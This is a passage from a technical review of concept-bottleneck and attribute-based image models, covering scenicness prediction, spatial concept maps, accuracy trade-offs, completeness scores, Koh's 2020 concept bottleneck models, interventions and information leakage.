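Here wᵢ is an overall weight for the attribute and b is a constant. As an invented example, suppose b is 4.4, rugged terrain adds 0.8, still water adds 1.5 and a road subtracts 0.9, so the score is 5.8. If the "road" is a reflection in the water, a user can set that map to zero, which raises the score to 6.7. In the trained model, hiking terrain, water and ice raised the score almost wherever they appeared, and metal, glass and wire lowered it. Farmland raised it slightly in the lower half of the picture and lowered it near the top.

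The attribute labels came from another dataset, SUN Attributes, and training alternated between the two sets, so no photograph needed both kinds of label. The scenicness error was weighted at a tenth so that the attributes would keep their meaning. The table compares versions of the model on 30,000 test photographs. Kendall's τ measures agreement in ranking, and a τ of 0.64 means that the model orders about 82% of photograph pairs correctly. Attribute precision is average precision on SUN Attributes.

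| Model | Root mean square error | Kendall's τ | Attribute precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without attributes | 0.987 | 0.640 | not applicable |
| Attributes trained first, then frozen | 1.24 | 0.496 | 33.1 |
| Attributes and score trained together | 1.01 | 0.607 | 41.8 |

Freezing the attribute detectors, as Losch did, increased the error by 25%, while joint training increased it by only 2.3%. Joint training normally risks distorting the attributes to suit the final task, but here attribute precision rose, which may be partly due to the extra rounds of attribute training in the joint stage. Marcos and colleagues also had four people label 90 ScenicOrNot photographs with the 33 attributes. The jointly trained model scored 50.1 on these photographs, about the same as the average agreement between annotators, 49.6. This small test checked the attributes directly on the new kind of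 photograph, which Losch's 2019 study did not do.

The model made two kinds of mistakes. Some came from wrong attributes, such as a lake reflection read as ice, which a user could spot on the maps. Others came from missing attributes, and correcting the maps wouldn't fix these because the maps are right. For example, "transport" lowers the score for a vintage tram as much as for any other vehicle, and a landfill scored well for being rugged because no attribute covers dirt.

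### Groups of attributes

In a sum, an attribute's contribution doesn't depend on what else is in the picture, yet a road through mountains may make a different impression from a road through an industrial estate. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, therefore combined attributes into groups before scoring. They used all 102 SUN attributes and computed the strength of group i as

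zᵢ = ∏ⱼ aⱼ^Gᵢⱼ,

where aⱼ is the probability of attribute j and the weights Gᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1 within a group. The product works like a soft "and". If a group gives equal weight to "rugged" and "snow", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its strength is √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85. If the probability of snow is only 0.01, the strength falls to 0.09.

The model scores each picture using only the K groups that contribute most to the score. Of 150 possible groups, only 9 mattered, and they drew on 27 of the 102 attributes, so the whole model fits into one diagram. With K = 5, τ was 0.609 and root mean square error was 1.018, compared with 0.645 and 0.940 for a network without attributes. Raising K to 7 did not improve the results, and even one group per picture gave a τ of 0.580. Attribute precision was 60.1, compared with 61.0 for a network trained on attributes alone. As in the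 2019 model, training everything together was essential, since τ was only 0.468 before that step.

The gap between the two models closed on new photographs. Marcos and colleagues ran both on 1.7 million Flickr pictures taken in Great Britain, averaged the predictions over map squares and compared them with the ScenicOrNot averages. With the coarsest squares, τ was 0.621 for the grouped model and 0.624 for the ordinary one, and the grouped model's error was lower, at 0.679 against 0.749. They suggest that the ordinary network had partly overfitted to ScenicOrNot. The grouped model may also have benefited from its tendency to predict scores near the average, which lowers the error when the reference values are themselves averages.

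### Spatial concept bottlenecks since 2025

Recent models keep the concept maps but no longer need people to draw them. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) have GPT list visual concepts for each class. They draw a red circle at each point of a 7 × 7 grid on every training picture and use CLIP to measure how well each concept fits the circled area. A linear layer learns to reproduce the resulting maps from the features of an existing network. The model then averages each map, and a final linear layer, usually restricted to a few concepts per class, predicts the class from these averages.

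On Places365, a set of scene photographs, the model classified 49.38% of the images correctly, compared with 48.56% for the original network, when both could use all their inputs. With the restricted final step, the figures were 46.73% and 38.46%. On ImageNet, without the restriction, the two were nearly level at 76.26% and 76.13%.

Losch's control applies here too. The underlying ResNet-50 has only 2,048 features, fewer than the 2,544 concepts in the Places365 model and the 4,741 in the ImageNet model, so even random detectors could pass on all the information in them. Matching the original network's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concept names are right. Benou and Riklin Raviv also provide better evidence by asking 25 people whether the pictures that most activate a concept share that concept. The ratings were clearly higher than for the original network's units.

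The concept maps also permit local interventions. The model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and the maps showed mainly sign-related concepts there. Raising the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region alone corrected the label. This is one selected case, and the person choosing the edit knew the right answer.

A map can also have the right name but respond to the wrong part of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that models that get their concepts from image-text systems often attend to unrelated regions, and trains a typical image feature for each concept to correct this. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested on birds whether a concept's strongest response lies nearer to the right body part than to a neighbouring one. The score was 0.519, close to chance, when every bird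 of a species had the same labels, and 0.569 when each photograph had its own.

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) builds location into the network's architecture. Each of the 293 bird attributes that belong to a body part can use information from that part only, so "throat colour" can't draw on the wing's features. Training also needs some pictures with the parts marked, to teach the network where each part is. About 27 of these pictures gave roughly three quarters of the pointing accuracy that the full set gave. Classification accuracy stayed within a point of the fully supervised model's however many marked pictures were used, even with none, when the maps pointed to the right place little more often than chance.

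## What accuracy the designs kept or lost

The nine designs perform different tasks and use different measures, so their accuracy figures can't be ranked against each other. The table compares each design with a baseline that performs the same task without the named concepts, or with guessing where no such baseline exists. Where a design has several versions, the table shows one described in earlier sections.

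| Design | Wiring | Concepts | Result and baseline | Test of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes | Bottleneck | 85 animal attributes | Xian and colleagues: 44.1% right with DAP and 59.9% with ALE, guessing 10% | None reported |
| PANDA | Attributes are the final answer | Nine attributes of people | Zhang and colleagues: mean average precision 79.0, whole-person features 67.5 | Not applicable |
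| Face and pedestrian networks | Side output | 27 pedestrian attributes | Lin and colleagues: right person first in 83.0% of searches, identity labels only 70.5% | Not applicable |
| Driving | Bottleneck | Six road indicators | Sauer and colleagues: 64% of trips completed in a new town, imitation network 38% | None reported |
| Word layers | Bottleneck | 256 words | Wu and colleagues: CIDEr 94, fine-tuned image features 73 | True words in place of all predicted ones |
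| Programs | Bottleneck | Objects with four attributes and a position | Yi and colleagues: 99.8% right, MAC network 98.9% | Replaced the shape recogniser, but edited no single values |
| Eye disease | Bottleneck | 15 tissue and scan-fault labels | De Fauw and colleagues: 5.5% wrong referrals, direct network 5.5% | None reported |
| Image search by text | Bottleneck | A caption and ten questions with answers | Bucher and colleagues: search 79.9, image features 72.7; classification 56.0, image features 61.1 | One example, edited by hand |
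| Street scenes | Bottleneck | 70 parts and materials | Losch and colleagues: mIoU 65.1 to 76.2 depending on the layer's position, retrained network 76.2 | Removed the parts of four classes on 500 pictures |

When the answer didn't have to pass through the concepts, adding them mostly raised accuracy. Predicting concepts as side outputs improved face landmark detection and pedestrian matching, and using them as extra inputs improved captions and game agents. A network that also has unnamed features can largely ignore a concept that doesn't help, so adding one carries little risk, but the gains still depended on careful training because a badly weighted extra task can make the main one worse. The improved features can also help with other tasks. In *Learning Deep Representation for Face Alignment with Auxiliary Attributes*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2014) pretrained a network on five facial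 points, with attributes as extra tasks, then fine-tuned it to place 68 or 194 points. It beat the earlier methods they compared it with.

Full bottlenecks had more varied results. Word layers and road indicators beat their baselines, the tissue map matched its baseline, and Marcos's landscape model made errors 2.3% larger than an ordinary network's. Bucher's text bottleneck lost five points on classification. The clearest loss was 11.1 points, from a street-scene layer placed just before the output.

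Only the street-scene studies varied both the position of the semantic layer and the number of concepts. Losch and colleagues found that the mIoU of the newer network, MS-OCRNet, fell from 79.6 without the layer to 78.2, 77.8 and 77.3 as they placed it progressively later. With PSPNet, however, a layer in the middle lowered mIoU less than an earlier one. Cutting the list to six concepts lowered accuracy far more than any change of position.

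### When the concepts are enough

A full bottleneck can match an ordinary network only if the concepts contain the information needed to predict the answer. Suppose a dataset has 200 equally common bird species, and all birds of a species have the same attribute values. Of these species, 180 have a unique combination of values. The other 20 form 10 pairs, and the two species in each pair have identical values.

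A classifier that receives only the true values can name every bird from the 180 species. For a bird from one of the pairs, it can do no better than pick one of the two species, which is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore at most

(180 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 200 = 95%.

Raising this limit requires adding a concept that separates the paired species, such as leg colour. A larger classifier or more photographs won't raise it.

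More generally, the best possible classifier picks the most common class for each combination of concept values c, so its accuracy is

Σ_c max_y p(y, c),

where p(y, c) is the share of photographs with class y and values c. If one species in a pair is three times as common as the other, always choosing the common one is right 75% of the time.

The formal condition for a bottleneck to lose nothing is that the answer y is independent of the image x given the concepts c:

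p(y | x, c) = p(y | c), also written y ⊥ x | c.

According to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, the design assumes that someone who knows the concept values would learn nothing more about the answer by looking at the picture. If that assumption fails, information needed for the task either gets lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it in a form that people can't read. In the bird example, a system that scored 97% would have to be using something other than the true attribute values.

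A concept list can be complete without giving perfect accuracy, because completeness depends on what the image shows. If two species look identical and differ only in their song, a photograph can't separate them, so the bottleneck loses no accuracy by confusing them.

### Measuring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a score for an existing network. They split the network into a first part, which computes the features of some middle layer, and a second part, h, which computes the answer from them. They then calculate concept scores v(x) from the features and train a small network g to reconstruct usable features from those scores alone. The unchanged second part produces an answer from the reconstruction. The completeness score is

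η = (accuracy of h(g(v(x))) − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing),

using the best g available. For example, if the original network is right 80% of the time, the version restricted to concepts 60% and guessing 0.5%, then η = 59.5/79.5 = 0.75. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they preserve the network's full accuracy.

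Yeh and colleagues also show that one missing concept can make all the others useless. Suppose the answer is "yes" when an odd number of three independent concepts are present, each with a probability of one half. Someone who knows only the first two is right half the time, because the answer still depends on the third, so η is 0. Adding the third concept raises η to 1. A concept's value therefore depends on which others are on the list, and engineers who test concepts one at a time could discard all three.

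A high completeness score doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Yeh and colleagues warn that if a set of concepts is complete but makes no sense to people, the network may rely on things that are hard to explain. Similarly, Losch's layer preserved accuracy when it had enough irrelevant detectors, whatever their names. The score is also calculated by dividing by the original network's accuracy, so a concept list would look more complete for a weak network than for a strong one.

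A design can lose accuracy because concepts are missing, because its concept predictions are wrong, or because its last step is too simple to combine them. Replacing the predictions with true values helps to separate these causes. Bucher's classification score rose by 16 points with human-written text, so imperfect text generation accounted for at least part of the shortfall. However, human text, like Wu's true words, may hold information that no generator could find in the picture.

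### Baselines that were too weak

A named layer shows a larger gain over a less developed baseline. In Wu's study, the word layer scored 38 CIDEr points higher than image features trained only on ImageNet, but only 8 points higher than the direct system from Vinyals's group.

PANDA's own whole-person network had a similar disadvantage, with two stages of convolution compared with four in each part network. Gkioxari's group later matched PANDA's mean score with a better pretrained network and no parts.

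A poorly chosen baseline can also make a named layer look worse. With Losch's layer at block 4, the network scored 2.3 points of mIoU below the original PSPNet but no lower than the retrained one.

Lin's pedestrian study and Marcos's landscape study compared versions of the same ResNet-50. De Fauw's group trained a direct network of the same design but used settings chosen for the two-stage system. Bucher's study has no comparable control, because its image baseline kept the pretrained features frozen.

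### Labels that only the named model received

Concept labels are extra training data, so a baseline without them has less to learn from. The fine-tuned features in Wu's study largely remove this difference, since the network behind them learned from the same 256 word labels but passed unnamed features to the caption writer. PANDA's whole-person network trained on Attributes 25K, like the part networks, so the additional people alone don't explain PANDA's lead over the whole-person network. In the game experiments, Zhou's group trained the combined network without map labels, which isolates the labels' effect.

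The comparison in DeepDriving has no such control, since the steering network was trained on far fewer images than the indicator network. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of the indicator network on 86,564 images, its average error in the distance to the car ahead was 8.6 metres instead of 4.7. The smaller set came from only two tracks, so variety may matter as well as quantity. They compared the two versions' errors but not their driving. A steering network trained on the full set might have driven better too.

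The detectors in Losch's layer compute weighted sums of features that the group had already frozen, so the concept labels couldn't add any information about the image. De Fauw's direct network received none of the 877 hand-labelled scans, but it reached the same error rate as the design that used them.

Whether extra labels make a comparison unfair depends on what the engineer wants to know. An engineer deciding whether to pay for concept labels needs to see the whole accuracy gain, including the part that comes from the labels. Measuring how much accuracy a network loses when its predictions must go through the concepts requires a baseline trained on the same labels.

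### Paths around the concepts

If unnamed image features also reach the last step, the final accuracy doesn't show how much the concepts contributed, so the system also needs to be tested without those features. In Yao's captioning study, the words alone came within 3 CIDEr points of the best version with image features. In Bucher's study, text alone scored 8.2 points lower on classification than text with image features. PANDA's part networks scored about 10 points lower without the whole-person features, although those features bypass the body parts rather than a layer of attributes.

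Six of the designs in the table, as well as zero-shot recognition, have a full bottleneck where the concepts enter, except that the car's own speed in the driving system and the question in question answering bypass it. The bottleneck rules out any other path around the concepts, but the concept scores themselves can still carry unnamed information.

Accuracy alone may not reveal a side channel. In Subramanian's tests, the counter that received image features was less than 3 points more accurate than the simplest counter without them, but the outputs of the modules before it were almost meaningless.

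The street-scene study comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It compares the layer with a retrained version of the same network, its labels can't add information about the picture, and it has no separate path around the concepts. Its results therefore give the best estimate of the accuracy lost to a bottleneck. With the same 70 concepts, the loss ranged from zero to 11.1 points, depending on where the layer was placed.

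### Three tests of readability

Researchers tested in different ways whether people could rely on the named values, and each test can miss a fault that another would catch.

Comparing a concept's values with human labels shows whether the concept is accurate. Mascharka's group measured how often a highlighted region fell on the right object, and Marcos's group compared attribute predictions with labels from four people. These tests find inaccurate detectors, but they don't show whether the network uses the accurate ones. The attributes in Lin's pedestrian network were about 85% accurate, yet changing them would have no effect on the search.

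Removing a concept shows whether the answer depends on it. This is especially useful for Losch's design, where many layers follow the named maps. Marcos and colleagues point out that such a highly non-linear step makes the link between concepts and answer "difficult to study", but an engineer can test that link by removing the building parts. At block 4, the removal that cut the IoU for buildings to zero also cut the IoU for walls from 51.4 to 2.8, probably because the network relabelled buildings as walls. After the pyramid, the IoU for walls fell only to 36.8. Block 4 preserved the most accuracy and made the network most dependent on the named parts, but removing them there had a larger side effect.

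Removing a map can't show that it is accurate, and neither test shows whether people notice errors. Only Bucher's study measured this, and its users caught 43% of the classifier's mistakes. They found 50% of the objects the classifier missed, and 81% of their flags for missed objects were right. Bucher and colleagues also trained a program to predict the mistakes from the image features and the encoded text. It found 41% of the missed objects, and 51% of its flags for them were right. Because the program also received the image features, its result doesn't show how much the text alone would reveal.

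How much these warnings help depends on what a system does with them. Discarding only the distrusted labels gave a mean average precision of 84.2. Discarding every picture with at least one distrusted label raised it slightly further, to 86.1, but left only 53% of the pictures.

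## Why concept bottleneck models drew more attention

In 2020, Koh and colleagues at Stanford and Google published *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The idea of predicting named concepts and computing the answer only from them was more than ten years old, and they say they are revisiting it. Yet most later research on concept layers starts from their paper, and much of it doesn't mention the designs of 2014 to 2019.

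### One recipe for any network

The recipe starts from an ordinary image network. Koh's group changes the width of one layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept, and adds an error term that ties each unit to its concept. Call the part before this layer g, which turns the image into concept scores, and the part after it f, which turns the scores into an answer. The group trained the two parts in three ways:

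- In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, and f learns to predict answers from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, as in De Fauw's eye system.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once from the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. With λ near 0 the result is an ordinary network, and a very large λ approaches sequential training.

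Koh and colleagues tested the method on the 200 bird species of CUB, with 112 attributes, and on knee x-rays. The x-ray task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The table shows the share of birds and attributes the models got wrong and, for the x-rays, the root mean square error in grades.

| Model | Species wrong | Attributes wrong | X-ray error |
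|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.175 | 0.093, read out afterwards | 0.441 |
| Attributes as a side output (multi-task) | 0.162 | not reported | 0.425 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 |

On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with joint training and by about 7 with the other two methods. The side-output network did best, much as in the pedestrian studies, but it doesn't allow interventions. On x-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance. Radiologists use the same ten findings to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define the answer. Few tasks have such a list.

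The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues sketch a reason for a simple case in which every relation is linear and the training set is very large. If the image has d numbers, there are k concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise in the answer and in the concept labels, then

(excess error with an independent bottleneck) / (excess error without one) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

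With 10 concepts, 1,000 numbers per image, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error of a model without one. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, the bound rises to about 0.5.

In another test, each bird species had its own kind of background in training and a different one at test time. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint and independent bottleneck models each misclassified 48.2%. The bottleneck models had a real advantage, but their accuracy was still poor.

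### Correcting concepts on test images

The paper stood out for its experiment on interventions, in which a program replaced predicted concept values with the recorded labels and recomputed the answer. No doctors or birdwatchers took part. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would take careful human studies.

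On the bird photographs, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the body part was visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections. The result is also optimistic, because they had replaced the labels of individual photographs with a majority vote over each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, so a correction supplies what is typical of the species and not necessarily what the photograph shows.

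The training method also affected how much corrections helped. With all ten x-ray concepts corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, because its f had learned from true concept labels and the corrected values looked like its training data. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. One joint model did worse after correction than before. It was trained with a λ of 0.01 instead of 1, which put little weight on the concepts, so its units did not match their names well.

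### The evidence for more attention

The table gives the number of papers on concept bottleneck models per year in the 2026 survey by Knab and colleagues. The last column counts the models in their list that took concept names or labels from a language model or an image-text model such as CLIP.

| Year | Papers | Using a language or image-text model |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 |
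| 2022 | 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 11 | 5 |
| 2024 | 33 | 16 |
| 2025 | 50 | 33 |

These figures show fast growth but are limited as a comparison. The survey's count starts in 2020, so it doesn't measure earlier interest, and it includes only papers that the survey classifies as concept bottleneck models. Research on explaining AI as a whole was also growing quickly in these years.

The survey's sparse coverage of the earlier designs is more telling. Its list of models begins with Koh and colleagues. It includes Losch's work only as the 2021 journal article, although Schiele co-wrote both the 2019 original and the survey. Lampert's and Kumar's groups share one sentence about attribute methods from before deep learning. Yi's question-answering system appears under neuro-symbolic AI, and Vinyals's captioning network appears in a passage on neighbouring fields whose intermediate results are "functionally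 similar" to concept layers. The reference list omits De Fauw's eye system, Bucher's text bottleneck, DeepDriving and Marcos's landscape model.

Papers closer to 2020 gave the predecessors more credit, though these few papers can't establish a trend. In 2021, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* listed Kumar, Lampert, De Fauw, Yi, Bucher and Losch alongside Koh as examples of one kind of model. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) attributes concept bottleneck models to both Losch's 2019 paper and Koh's. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) calls Koh's paper the seminal work and credits it with first demonstrating that any deep classifier can become a concept-based model. That credit holds only for classifiers, since Losch had already converted a trained segmentation network.

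### Weighing the explanations

The reasons for this difference are mostly inferred from how researchers described each other's work in the literature, which is weaker evidence than a test of why they cited it.

Koh and colleagues describe the deep bottlenecks before theirs mainly as "targeted tools for solving particular tasks", which fits most of them. A group working on skin lesions couldn't have reused DeepDriving's 13 indicators or De Fauw's tissue labels, whereas the general recipe from 2020 needs only images with labelled concepts. The earlier groups also had no common name for their approach. They wrote about attributes, affordance indicators, high-level concepts, modules and semantic bottlenecks, so a search for one of these terms would miss the others. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) mentions a 2018 method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition,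 that built a concept layer from labelled data but wasn't called a concept bottleneck model. It is plausible, though only an inference, that such work had fewer readers because it lacked the name. Neither explanation accounts for Losch's semantic bottleneck, which had nearly the same name and could also go into other networks.

Probably the most important difference between Koh's paper and Losch's is that Koh's group measured the effect of corrections a user might make. Their 2020 experiment plotted error against the number of corrected concepts, which gave later groups a curve to try to improve on. Koh's group called the ability to intervene on concepts "previously unexplored", which is fair if it means measured corrections of this kind. Before 2020 there were Bucher's hand-edited example, Losch's removals and the tests that replaced all the predicted concepts with human ones. *There Was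 Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) uses the experiment as a standardised protocol, and Knab and colleagues name intervention as one of three main advantages of these models. Intervention has attracted researchers more than users, however, since Knab's group finds that tests with real people are still scarce.

PANDA, the pedestrian networks and the zero-shot systems were designed for accuracy or for recognising new classes, so people looking for explainable models had little reason to read about them. This explains why the older designs drew less attention, but not those of 2018 and 2019, since De Fauw, Bucher, Losch and Marcos all presented readability as a reason for their designs.

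Schwalbe traces the interest in explaining finished networks to the European Union's data protection regulation and a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, both from 2016, and then to Network Dissection in 2017 and concept activation vectors in 2018. A concept activation vector is a direction among a layer's features that points towards examples of a concept, such as stripes. Researchers take a small step in that direction and see how much the network's answer changes. The method works on any finished network, but only if the network has learned the concept. The table of Koh's results illustrates this problem, since reading attributes out of an ordinary network gave 9.3% errors, about three times as many as the bottleneck models made. Been Kim, who led the 2018 work on concept activation vectors, is also an author of the 2020 paper, so the link between the two is documented.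 The 2020 paper addressed a question that many people were already asking, but so did Losch's a year earlier, so this interest explains the growth of the field better than it explains who got the credit.

Koh and colleagues name the need for labelled concepts as a drawback. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues removed the need for people to label them. Their method uses the language model GPT-3 to list concepts for each class, filters out phrases that are too close to a class name or to each other, and trains the concept units to match scores from CLIP. On ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts, the model's accuracy was 71.95%, about four points below that of the original network. However, the concept units inherit CLIP's mistakes. Benou and Riklin Raviv later took a similar approach to concept maps.

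The table of papers supports this explanation for the later years. The yearly count rose by 39 from 2023 to 2025, and models that relied on language or image-text models account for 28 of these. Some of those groups might otherwise have used hand-made labels, so the effect may be smaller. Easier labeling can't explain why researchers built on Koh's paper, though, because its method needed labels too. Wu's word layer had even taken its labels from existing captions, which required no extra labeling.

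### Leakage

Later researchers found that leakage, the extra information in concept scores, affects these models too. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give the example of cats and dogs described only by "fur" and "tail". These concepts can't distinguish the two animals because both have fur and tails.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that g gives every cat 0.97 for fur and 0.95 for a tail, and every dog 0.95 for fur and 0.97 for a tail. Both concepts count as present for every animal, so concept accuracy is perfect. But f can learn to answer "cat" whenever the fur score is higher, and it will always be right. If a user then sees that a dog has fur and sets its fur score to 1, that score exceeds the tail score of 0.97, and the answer changes to "cat", which is wrong even though the user's correction was accurate.

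Joint training favours codes that use small differences in concept scores to tell animals apart. Lowering one score from 0.97 to 0.95 raises that concept's error, −log p, from 0.030 to 0.051, but cuts the error in the answer from 0.69, the value for a coin toss between two animals, to almost zero. Koh's joint bird model weighted concept error by λ = 0.01, which would shrink the increase to about 0.0002.

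Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a sequential model to predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Their data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were always "no" and couldn't help with the task. The model still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Its score for "is a 4" depended on how closely each digit resembled a 4, so it contained a good deal of information about the digit's shape.

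A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but a joint model had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two determine the answer half the time and leave it at even odds otherwise, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999. Its two concept scores had also encoded information about the third quantity, and each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

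The obvious remedy for the leak is to pass on only 0 or 1 for each concept. Havasi and colleagues find that this works but lowers accuracy, because the model can then use only the listed concepts. They add a few unnamed yes/no units as a side channel, which the user can switch off when the concepts alone must explain the answer. They also predict the concepts one after another, so that predicting fur makes the model less likely to predict scales. Mahinpei's group is less confident in the remedy, since even yes/no values for meaningless concepts can pass on information.

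Almudévar and colleagues objected that the concept error trains each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from holding other information. To test this, they left some properties off the concept list and measured how much the units revealed about them beyond what the listed concepts did. On two sets of computer-generated pictures, the units of a concept bottleneck model removed 18% and 28% of the uncertainty about the omitted properties that mattered for the task. On photographs of birds and animals, they removed only 3.8% and 1.4%, about as much as a network without concepts.

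Their version penalises any variation in a unit that its concept doesn't explain. At the strictest setting, the leak disappeared on the generated pictures, but accuracy on one of the two sets fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Nearly everything the unpenalised model got right on that set had depended on information outside its concepts. On birds, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the errors of ordinary bottleneck models, but on the animals, where little leaked, correction worked about equally well for all the methods. "Never a bottleneck" therefore seems too strong a claim to make about every dataset.

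*Position: In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that the evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive, and that removing it makes models impractical in realistic settings. This position is reasonable if the concepts only have to accompany a good answer, but harder to accept if a doctor is supposed to correct them.

### Do the earlier designs share the fault?

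Leakage affects the answer when the scores can carry extra information and a learned step has been able to use it. Several of the earlier designs meet both conditions. The table is based on how each system works, not on measurements of leakage.

| Design | What the last step receives | How that step works | Room for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | Attribute probabilities | Fixed formula | Little |
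| DeepDriving | 13 measurements | Hand-written controller | Little |
| Yi's question answering | Definite table entries | Ordinary Python code | Almost none |
| De Fauw's eye system | One tissue label per voxel | Network trained on predicted maps | Some, through the pattern of labelling mistakes |
| Wu's word layer | 256 probabilities | LSTM trained on predicted words | Yes |
| Marcos's landscape model | 33 attribute maps | Weighted sum, trained jointly | Yes |
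| Losch's street scenes | 70 maps of raw scores | Many layers trained on predicted maps | Yes |
| Bucher's text bottleneck | Sentences | LSTM, with text generators tuned to the task | Yes, through the choice of words |

Mahinpei and colleagues do not make this distinction and suspect that leakage may always be a problem in models of this kind. That seems too pessimistic for Yi's system, whose Python code compares the entry "cube" with the word "cube" and cannot learn a second meaning for it. DeepDriving's controller likewise treats an estimate of 12 metres as 12 metres, whatever else in the picture influenced it.

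There is stronger reason to suspect that Wu's word layer passes on side information. Its detectors were trained before the LSTM, as in the digit experiment, and the LSTM could use small differences among the 256 probabilities that have little to do with the words. Some of the layer's good caption scores may come from this. Wu's group could hardly have noticed, because they replaced all the words at once and compared caption scores, which doesn't separate the effect of better words from the effect of losing side information. Correcting a few words at a time might have shown it.
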